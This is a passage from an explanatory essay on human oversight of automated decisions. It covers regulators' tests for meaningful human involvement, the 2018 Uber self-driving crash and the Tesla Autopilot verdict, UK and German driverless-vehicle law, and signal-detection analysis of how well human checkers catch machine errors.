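| Reviews the decision while the review can still affect the outcome | Both |
| Can influence the outcome | Effective |
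| Has the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Effective |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Monitoring |
| Takes into account the relevant data and factors | Monitoring |

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Building the system does not count as involvement either, since it happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant.

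One of the ICO's examples qualifies this last point. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its terminal rejects the others, the terminal only applies the shop's decision. But when a lettings platform's software weighs up a tenant's payment history, behaviour and ratings from landlords, it makes a decision of its own. By the same reasoning, when an officer launches an anti-tank weapon to search a grid square the officer has chosen, the weapon makes its own decision about what counts as a tank.

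The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment. Most employers told the regulator that their automated tools only supported decisions, because managers chose the candidates. In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, but she may still properly decide about the green candidates. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said that they automated rejections entirely.

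The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Judging a case and watching a system

These tests concern a person's influence over a single decision, and none of them requires anyone to watch the system continuously. Suppose a lender's scoring model underrates people who have recently moved house. Ten loan officers carefully review every file and can overrule the score. Each sees a few recent movers a month, and no single refusal looks odd. Every decision has meaningful human involvement, but nobody notices the pattern. An analyst who studied all the refusals once a week might notice it, but her work would not make any of those decisions less automated.

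EU data protection law deals with such errors separately. The CJEU requires any national law that authorises automated decisions to make organisations use appropriate statistical methods and keep the risk of error low. Organisations can meet this duty without giving the loan officers anything more to monitor.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight more broadly. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes it as active involvement in monitoring a system's operations and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. It cites Sterz, Baum and colleagues for this definition, although they classed monitoring a system's performance as an additional duty. The EDPS says it offers no legal interpretation, so its definition does not add a monitoring duty to Article 22.

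When there are too many decisions to review individually, the EDPS suggests that people check a representative sample. It acknowledges that this usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in the remaining cases may go unnoticed. A bank could reasonably use sampling to gain some monitoring control over the model, and also have loan officers so that each applicant has somebody who could change her result.

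### The clerk who always approves

Suppose a bank's computer cannot send out a refusal until a clerk clicks "approve", and he clicks it 300 times a day without opening a file. Baum and Laux criticise Article 22 because a perfunctory step like this can satisfy its wording. Their criticism fits the wording better than the regulators' reading, since the clerk's clicks would not count as meaningful involvement under either the European guidelines or the ICO's.

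If the person who signs off can change a decision but never reads the file, he has effective control without monitoring control, like a driver looking at his phone, and giving him more authority would not help.

The person who signs off may also have less effective control than he appears to. He can stop a rejection letter by refusing to sign off, but the applicant still has no loan while her file waits. He can help her only if he is able to change the result. A compulsory signature protects people better when the system's recommendation is to take away something they already have, such as a benefit, because they keep it until somebody signs.

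His colleague reads every file and often sees that the score is wrong, but her manager forbids her to overrule it. She has monitoring control without effective control. Something similar happened in Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category, but according to the EDPS, heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it because they feared scrutiny from above.

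Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and the discrepancies often led to debt notices. The EDPS says that staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the system. But managers put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, which gave staff good reason not to check them, and many processed them without proper review. Frankfurt's coasting driver has to be prepared to intervene as well as able to, and people in a badly run office can lose that readiness while keeping their formal powers.

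A high approval rate may mean that a bank's clerk is careless, powerless, or good at the job and working with an accurate system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement.

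Planted errors, like the wrong dose in the pharmacist's queue, are more informative. The EDPS describes X-ray screening software that inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the operator whether she caught them. If the bank planted absurd refusals and the clerk approved them all, the bank would still have to find out why.

### Giving the clerk grounds to object

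*Design for operator contestability* (2025) argues that, to disagree with a system for good reason, operators must have access to the reasons that would defeat its output, as well as the authority and capacity to act on them. Philosophers call such reasons defeaters. An undercutting defeater shows that the output is unreliable in a particular case, and a rebutting defeater is independent evidence that it is wrong. If a credit agency has mixed up an applicant's file with her namesake's, a clerk who learns of it has an undercutting defeater. He can no longer rely on her low score, but he doesn't know whether she is a good risk. Ten years of statements showing that she paid every instalment on time would be a rebutting defeater.

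Authority to overrule a score is of little use without access to the reasons for it. The lender's staff may have been entitled to overrule SCHUFA's score for OQ, but SCHUFA did not disclose the factors or their weights. If some of her data was wrong, as she alleged, a clerk who saw only the score could not have discovered it. He might have found evidence against the score in her payslips if the lender had collected them and given him time to read them, but a clerk who has to sign off on 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each.

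Software that can warn a clerk about a problem could often act on the problem itself. If it detects two dates of birth in a file, for example, it can withhold the score automatically. This is probably safer for known faults, since a tired clerk may click past the warning. The clerk is more useful when information comes from outside the system. If an applicant rings to say that an unpaid debt belongs to her former husband, someone has to decide whether to believe her and how that should affect the decision.

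Access to defeaters gives the clerk some monitoring control, but only over the file in front of him. If an applicant's file includes her former husband's debts because the agency's software routinely confuses people who once shared an address, the clerk can correct her case without learning that there are thousands like it. The bank would be more likely to discover the wider problem if it recorded why its clerks overruled scores and sent those reasons to the agency.

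Applicants can supply the missing facts more easily if they know what their score is based on. Rijo reports that the CJEU, in a later case in February 2025, required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they had actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim before the competent authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA did when OQ asked how it had arrived at her score.

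## Self-driving cars with and without a person watching

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have two or three seconds to notice a problem and act, after hours in which nothing has gone wrong, whereas a bank clerk who is unsure about a refusal can leave the decision until morning.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software was driving while an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was on the loop and could override the car at any moment by braking or turning the wheel.

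### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | What the software predicted or did |
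|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
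| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore registered Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, each apparently standing still or moving along the next lane. The car slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

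The software didn't brake hard even after it recognised the emergency. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had set the software to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real, and gave the person in the driver's seat time to take over. But the software didn't signal to Vasquez that the second had begun. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without trying to soften the impact.

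The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup turned both off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that Volvo's sensors worked ideally, so they may overstate how well the braking would have performed. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research restaged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

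A camera facing the driver's seat showed that Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber had mounted in the car, but the tablet's records showed no activity. Her lawyers later said instead that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

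### Who could have stopped the car

Vasquez could have stopped the car in time if she had been watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. Vasquez therefore had effective control for most of the time that she was looking down, but by the time she looked up it was too late to stop. A furnace engineer with a broken gauge can still control the gas valve however long the gauge stays broken, but a supervisor who stops watching the road soon loses the power to intervene as well.

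The board named her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing the people in its cars ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. The board attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, while probably impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of the tests as contributing factors.

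Uber's decisions had made Vasquez's job harder. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop about how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet in place of the laptop, and this change let the company run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to make a note, and nobody sat beside her who might see a hazard first or ask her to put her phone away.

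Uber was also supposed to be watching Vasquez. Supervisors could review video from the camera that faced her, but the NTSB found that they rarely looked at it, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for good performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber was already recording the behaviour it needed to know about, unlike OpenAI, which had no test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

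Uber also knew that people cross mid-block. It trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had therefore prepared its operators for a hazard that it had left out of the software, and relied on them to handle it. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, this was a control gap, and Uber was the enabler with a duty to close it.

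The board thought this a poor plan because research had consistently found that people are very bad at watching automation for failures. People also tend to become more complacent as the automation improves. The experiments behind this claim deserve a closer look, but even a conscientious person in Vasquez's seat might have missed something over enough nights. Vasquez, however, had already been careless that evening, looking down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road during her first lap.

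Uber's later changes suggest that it could have done much more before the crash. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It dropped the one-second delay and made the software keep a record of where an object had been. It also changed the frequency of its own radars, which solved the radar problem and let it leave Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. Uber was testing its own repair, so the simulation is not independent evidence. Still, most of these changes would have helped Herzberg whether or not Vasquez was looking at the road.

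### One conviction

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. Criminal charges were up to local prosecutors. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a March letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

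Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence counted as a felony, but a court could reduce it to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

According to NHPR, the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber had also given her the second operator's note-taking. Her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone, and that a crash had been inevitable.

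*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez or anyone else to respond instantly. Being unable to do so would be a good defence for a driver whose first warning was the alert that sounded a fifth of a second before impact. It is a weaker defence for Vasquez, whose job was to watch throughout and who would have had two to four seconds if she had been watching. It is much less clear that a company can reasonably expect someone to sit alone at night and watch a car drive itself round the same 11-mile loop, 73 times in Vasquez's case, without their attention ever wandering.

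### The moral crumple zone

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against the backup driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the research institute Data & Society, treats this as an example of a wider pattern. She defines a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

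Her main examples predate self-driving cars. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, and the operators had wrongly inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They had effective control of the pumps without monitoring control of the reactor. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 stalled their aircraft over the Atlantic. At one point its nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

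Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has not failed by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Uber's one-second delay worked similarly, because the software did what Uber had designed it to do, and the design assumed that Vasquez would act.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer's responsibility. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

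Vasquez fits the idea less well than the operators at Three Mile Island do. She had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, and she was breaking a rule that Uber had taught her, so those who blamed her were right that she had control. The idea better describes how the blame was shared out, because she alone was convicted over a death that several of Uber's decisions had made more likely. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, and says her subject is public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The final report complicates her account because official investigators put the operator first but also criticised the company at length. There may also have been sound legal reasons not to prosecute Uber, though Polk's letter gives none.

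### A Florida jury divides the fault

Herzberg's family settled with Uber, so no jury decided how much of the fault was the company's. A Miami jury did decide this for Tesla, in a case about a customer's car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

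Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that nothing was wrong with the car. CBT News reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which left most of the fault with McGee, who had already settled with the victims. The verdict required Tesla to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

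According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the victims' lawyers mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did not adequately check whether they were paying attention. The lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the car could do more than it could.

Uber's software did not have the first kind of fault, because it would engage only on routes Uber had already mapped. Herzberg was crossing one of those routes, so the restriction did not protect her. The theory about attention applies to both companies, because each relied on the driver to watch and neither did enough to check that the driver was watching.

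The Marquette article points out that McGee could have recovered nothing if he had sued Tesla himself. In most states, a driver who bears most of the fault for a crash cannot recover damages from the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer was a third responsible, as Tesla was here. Tesla had to pay in this case because the people injured in the crash were bystanders.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing among other things that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

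Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), describes the Chamber's objection that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. That objection is serious if juries start to design cars in hindsight, but an industry standard for checking drivers' attention may itself be too low, and product liability law exists partly to let courts say so. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the division of fault doesn't settle whether the award is justified, because it measures only what each party contributed to one crash. Punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and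 a decision about Autopilot's design affects every car that has it.

Electrek reports that the office of Florida's attorney general also filed a submission with the appeals court. A state bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The verdict offers an alternative to the moral crumple zone, because a jury that can divide fault by percentages can blame both a careless driver and a careless company. But a verdict comes years after the crash, and it doesn't change the driver's task of watching a machine when he seldom has to intervene.

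### Britain's definition of a car that nobody watches

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* removes that task. It defines a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" if its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The definition separates control from monitoring, as Wiener and Curry did for aircraft, and applies only when a person is doing neither.

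Under the definition alone, the car would seem to have been travelling autonomously for the five seconds Vasquez was looking at her phone, because nobody was monitoring it. The Act prevents a driver's inattention from turning an ordinary car into a self-driving one by requiring authorisation, which depends on what the vehicle is capable of. Someone must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely (to an acceptably safe standard) and legally (with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction). A car whose software did not account for people crossing mid-block would presumably fail this test.

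Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot should not count as self-driving either. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this applies to "hands off, eyes on" features, which steer by themselves while the driver watches. The law firm adds that companies will need to be careful not to mislead customers about whether such features are self-driving.

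Ministers decide what is acceptably safe with the help of a statement of safety principles, which Parliament has to approve. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that authorised vehicles must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human. This comparison can reveal software failures like the one in the crash that killed Herzberg. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have avoided her or at least hit her at a lower speed, but the software did neither.

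The Act gives duties to three parties. The first is the company behind the vehicle, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which the Act calls an authorised self-driving entity. It must ensure that the vehicle keeps passing the test for as long as the vehicle is authorised, including after software updates. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests why a single test before release would not be enough.

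A licensed operator is responsible for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, as in a driverless taxi, and has a general duty to detect and deal with problems during the journey. This duty requires monitoring, but not a person constantly watching each car. An operator could meet it with staff who respond when a car sends an alert that it is stuck or has hit something. The definition of autonomous travel allows this because it rules out only a person who is watching in order to intervene immediately.

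On other journeys, someone in the vehicle can take over. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the user-in-charge if they are in a position to control the vehicle but are not controlling it. The user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of the way the vehicle drives itself. If it runs a red light while they are reading a novel, the police cannot prosecute them, but the regulator can take action against the company. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, because the vehicle may issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over. The demand must give them enough time to respond, and after that time they lose their immunity for what happens next.

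A user-in-charge therefore keeps some effective control while the car does the monitoring. Unlike Lucy's car, which took control back when she failed to see an obstruction, a car with a user-in-charge has to detect when it should hand control over. The Tempe crash shows how this can fail. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the whole trip. It was wrong about Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting a problem, and a car like that would not have issued a transition demand until it was too late. According to Elish, Google's self-driving project gave up on cars that hand over to a human in difficult situations because it could not reasonably solve the handover problem. The Act allows such cars only if they can also cope safely with a person who does not respond.

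Since the occupant no longer protects anyone from faults that the car can't detect, regulators have to find them in other ways. The Act requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles on the road. It also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information, and a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable, as can an individual nominated by the company to answer for its information. This partly meets the tracing condition, although it doesn't guarantee that the person who may be blamed understands the software. But if a company in Uber's position knew that its software did not account for the possibility of pedestrians crossing mid-block, and left this out of its application, its managers could face prison or a fine.

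### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany reached a similar position earlier, with an amendment to its Road Traffic Act that took effect in July 2021. The amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, but each must have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can be in a control centre miles away. The supervisor must be able to switch off the autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes.

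The statute requires the vehicle to drive with no one at the controls and without permanent monitoring by the supervisor. The vehicle must recognise when it reaches the limits of its abilities, stop safely and alert the supervisor. The supervisor must then assess the situation from the data the vehicle sends, and must switch off the system without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

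Suppose a delivery van is blocking a narrow street and a driverless shuttle can get past only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the street. If she approves, it goes round the van. She is in the loop for this decision and on the loop for the rest of the journey. The shuttle also checks her decision, and must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. She can be much less attentive than Uber required Vasquez to be, because the shuttle is standing still while she decides, and a slow answer delays the passengers without putting anyone in danger.

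British law makes a licensed organisation responsible for responding to problems, whereas German law also requires a specific person who can step in. The German requirement makes it easier to identify who decided to send a shuttle across a white line. It could also create a new crumple zone, if a supervisor approves a manoeuvre based on poor data and investigators look no further than her decision. German law partly offsets this risk by giving companies duties too. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the vehicle's electronics and protect them against attack. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The vehicle must also record accidents, near-accidents and interventions by the supervisor, and the federal motor transport authority can demand these records.

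### What is in force

German companies have been able to apply for approval since the rules took effect there, but most of the British scheme is not yet in force. The sections of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that define autonomous travel and the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. A year later, SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's review, described them as still not in force. The official text, updated to 20 May 2026, lists further changes that have yet to take effect. The government has said it aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver who stops watching the road while the car steers itself has no immunity as a user-in-charge.

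The British Act therefore can't yet provide evidence about whether its approach reduces risk. But the Act and the German law show that a legislature can stop requiring the person in a car to watch it continuously and can give safety and reporting duties to organisations instead. Both countries still require the vehicle to monitor itself continuously, someone outside it to respond when it needs help, and a public authority to have access to information about what happened across many journeys.

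Both laws also depend on the vehicle being good enough to drive unwatched before anyone stops watching it, and Uber's car was still in development. The NTSB recommended more supervision for cars at that stage. It wanted the federal government to require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to check that their plans included adequate monitoring of whether the person in the driver's seat was paying attention.

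## Experiments on people who check a machine's decisions

The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash relied on research showing that people are very bad at watching automation for failures. A single crash can't show how bad they are, because nobody knows how many other drivers would have looked up in time. In an experiment, researchers can give the same faulty output to many people and count how many notice. They can also count how often people change output that was right, which an accident investigation rarely reveals.

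### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Baum and colleagues, defines an effective overseer as someone who meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | A doctor knows too little about a disease to spot a wrong diagnosis |
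| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests | A racist who oversees university admissions overrides high rankings for people of colour |

Causal power is effective control. Epistemic access is close to monitoring control but a little broader, because it also requires the overseer to know which intervention would work.

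Someone can have both kinds of control and still fail on the other two conditions, self-control and intentions. Self-control includes being attentive as well as sober and rested, and a badly designed job can make that impossible even for a conscientious person. Intentions can go wrong without malice. A personnel manager who has to hire the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings may find that the two duties conflict. An overseer who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful output through to avoid writing one.

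Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. Their definition requires "sufficient" power and knowledge, but they don't specify how much is sufficient. That matters because a well-meaning, attentive overseer with a working override can still make things worse by overturning too many good decisions.

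### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the machine. The checker's response is a hit if she flags a wrong decision and a miss if she lets it through. Flagging a right decision is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct rejection.

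The checker's sensitivity and response bias determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong decisions from right ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she sees. A nervous checker and a relaxed one may be equally sensitive, but the nervous one will report errors more readily and so have more hits and more false alarms.

Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 loan decisions a week and gets 50 of them wrong. An employee checks them all and flags 30 of the wrong decisions (60 per cent) and 38 of the 950 right ones (4 per cent). The bank can reverse only half of the flagged decisions before they take effect, so it corrects 15 errors and overturns 19 right decisions. It ends the week with 54 wrong decisions instead of 50.

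If the bank gave its checker more power by delaying its letters and reversing every decision she flags, it would correct 30 errors but overturn 38 right decisions. The number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 58.

Checking leaves the number of errors unchanged when the bank overturns as many right decisions as wrong ones. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, this happens when 950 × *f* = 50 × 0.6, so *f* is 30 ÷ 950, or about 3.2 per cent. The share of decisions that the bank can reverse does not affect this figure, because it multiplies both sides of the equation.

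| False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions if half are reversible | Wrong decisions if all are reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.5 | 39 |
| 3.2% | 50 | 50 |
| 4% | 54 | 58 |
| 6% | 63.5 | 77 |

More effective control amplifies the effect of the checker's judgement, so it removes more errors below the break-even rate and adds more above it. Before an organisation gives its checkers more power to override the machine, it should therefore find out how well they can tell correct decisions from wrong ones.

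The break-even rate also falls as the machine improves. If the software made only five wrong decisions in 1,000 and the checker still caught 60 per cent of them, she would break even by flagging just 0.3 per cent of the right ones. So a checker who reduced errors with one model may add errors with a better one, even if she checks just as well as before.

### Where to set the threshold

The bank's checker isn't bad at telling right from wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people correcting AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

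d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A hit rate of 60 per cent gives 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent gives −1.75, so her sensitivity is 2.0. Someone who flagged decisions at random would score zero.

She flags decisions on too little evidence, given how many of them are right. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she should flag a decision only when what she sees is 19 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, because there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one. Her actual threshold is about 4.5 times, on the usual assumption that the evidence from right and wrong decisions follows two bell curves of equal width.

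With the same sensitivity and a threshold of 19, she would flag about 32 per cent of the wrong decisions, roughly half as many as before, and 0.7 per cent of the right ones. If the bank could reverse everything she flagged, it would correct 16 errors and overturn about six right decisions. That would leave 40 wrong decisions, fewer than before.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. In the original example, where she has full power to reverse decisions, she corrects 30 errors and creates 38. If an uncorrected error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an overturned right decision, her work reduces harm even though it increases the number of mistakes. If an uncorrected error is five times as harmful, the best threshold is 3.8, close to the one she already uses. The bank therefore can't judge her by counting mistakes unless it has decided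 how much each kind matters.

Accuracy figures can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that most evaluations of AI-assisted decisions measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, so they don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand. Two forensic analysts might identify suspects with equal accuracy even though one accuses more innocent people and the other lets more guilty people go.

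Unfairness is harder to score than inaccuracy. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection theory to unfairness, but note that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without an agreed standard, reviewers may disagree about whether flagging a particular output was a hit or a false alarm.

### Automation bias and the decline of vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking into the matter oneself. It leads to two common kinds of mistake, according to the review of earlier research in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). People make errors of omission when they don't notice that the machine has gone wrong, and errors of commission when they follow the machine without considering evidence against it.

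These mistakes may need different remedies. A doctor who never opens the scan has no evidence of her own, so her sensitivity is low, and she needs time and a reason to look. Another doctor sees a shadow on the scan but defers to software that reports nothing. She has the evidence, but her threshold for reporting it is too high. More information may not help her, but she might speak up if her hospital made it easier to disagree with the software.

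In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention. Attention is limited, and people have little reason to use it checking a machine that is almost always right. Sterz and colleagues note that turning to other tasks can be rational in such cases. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

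People who use AI at work recognise this. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately relaxed when little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

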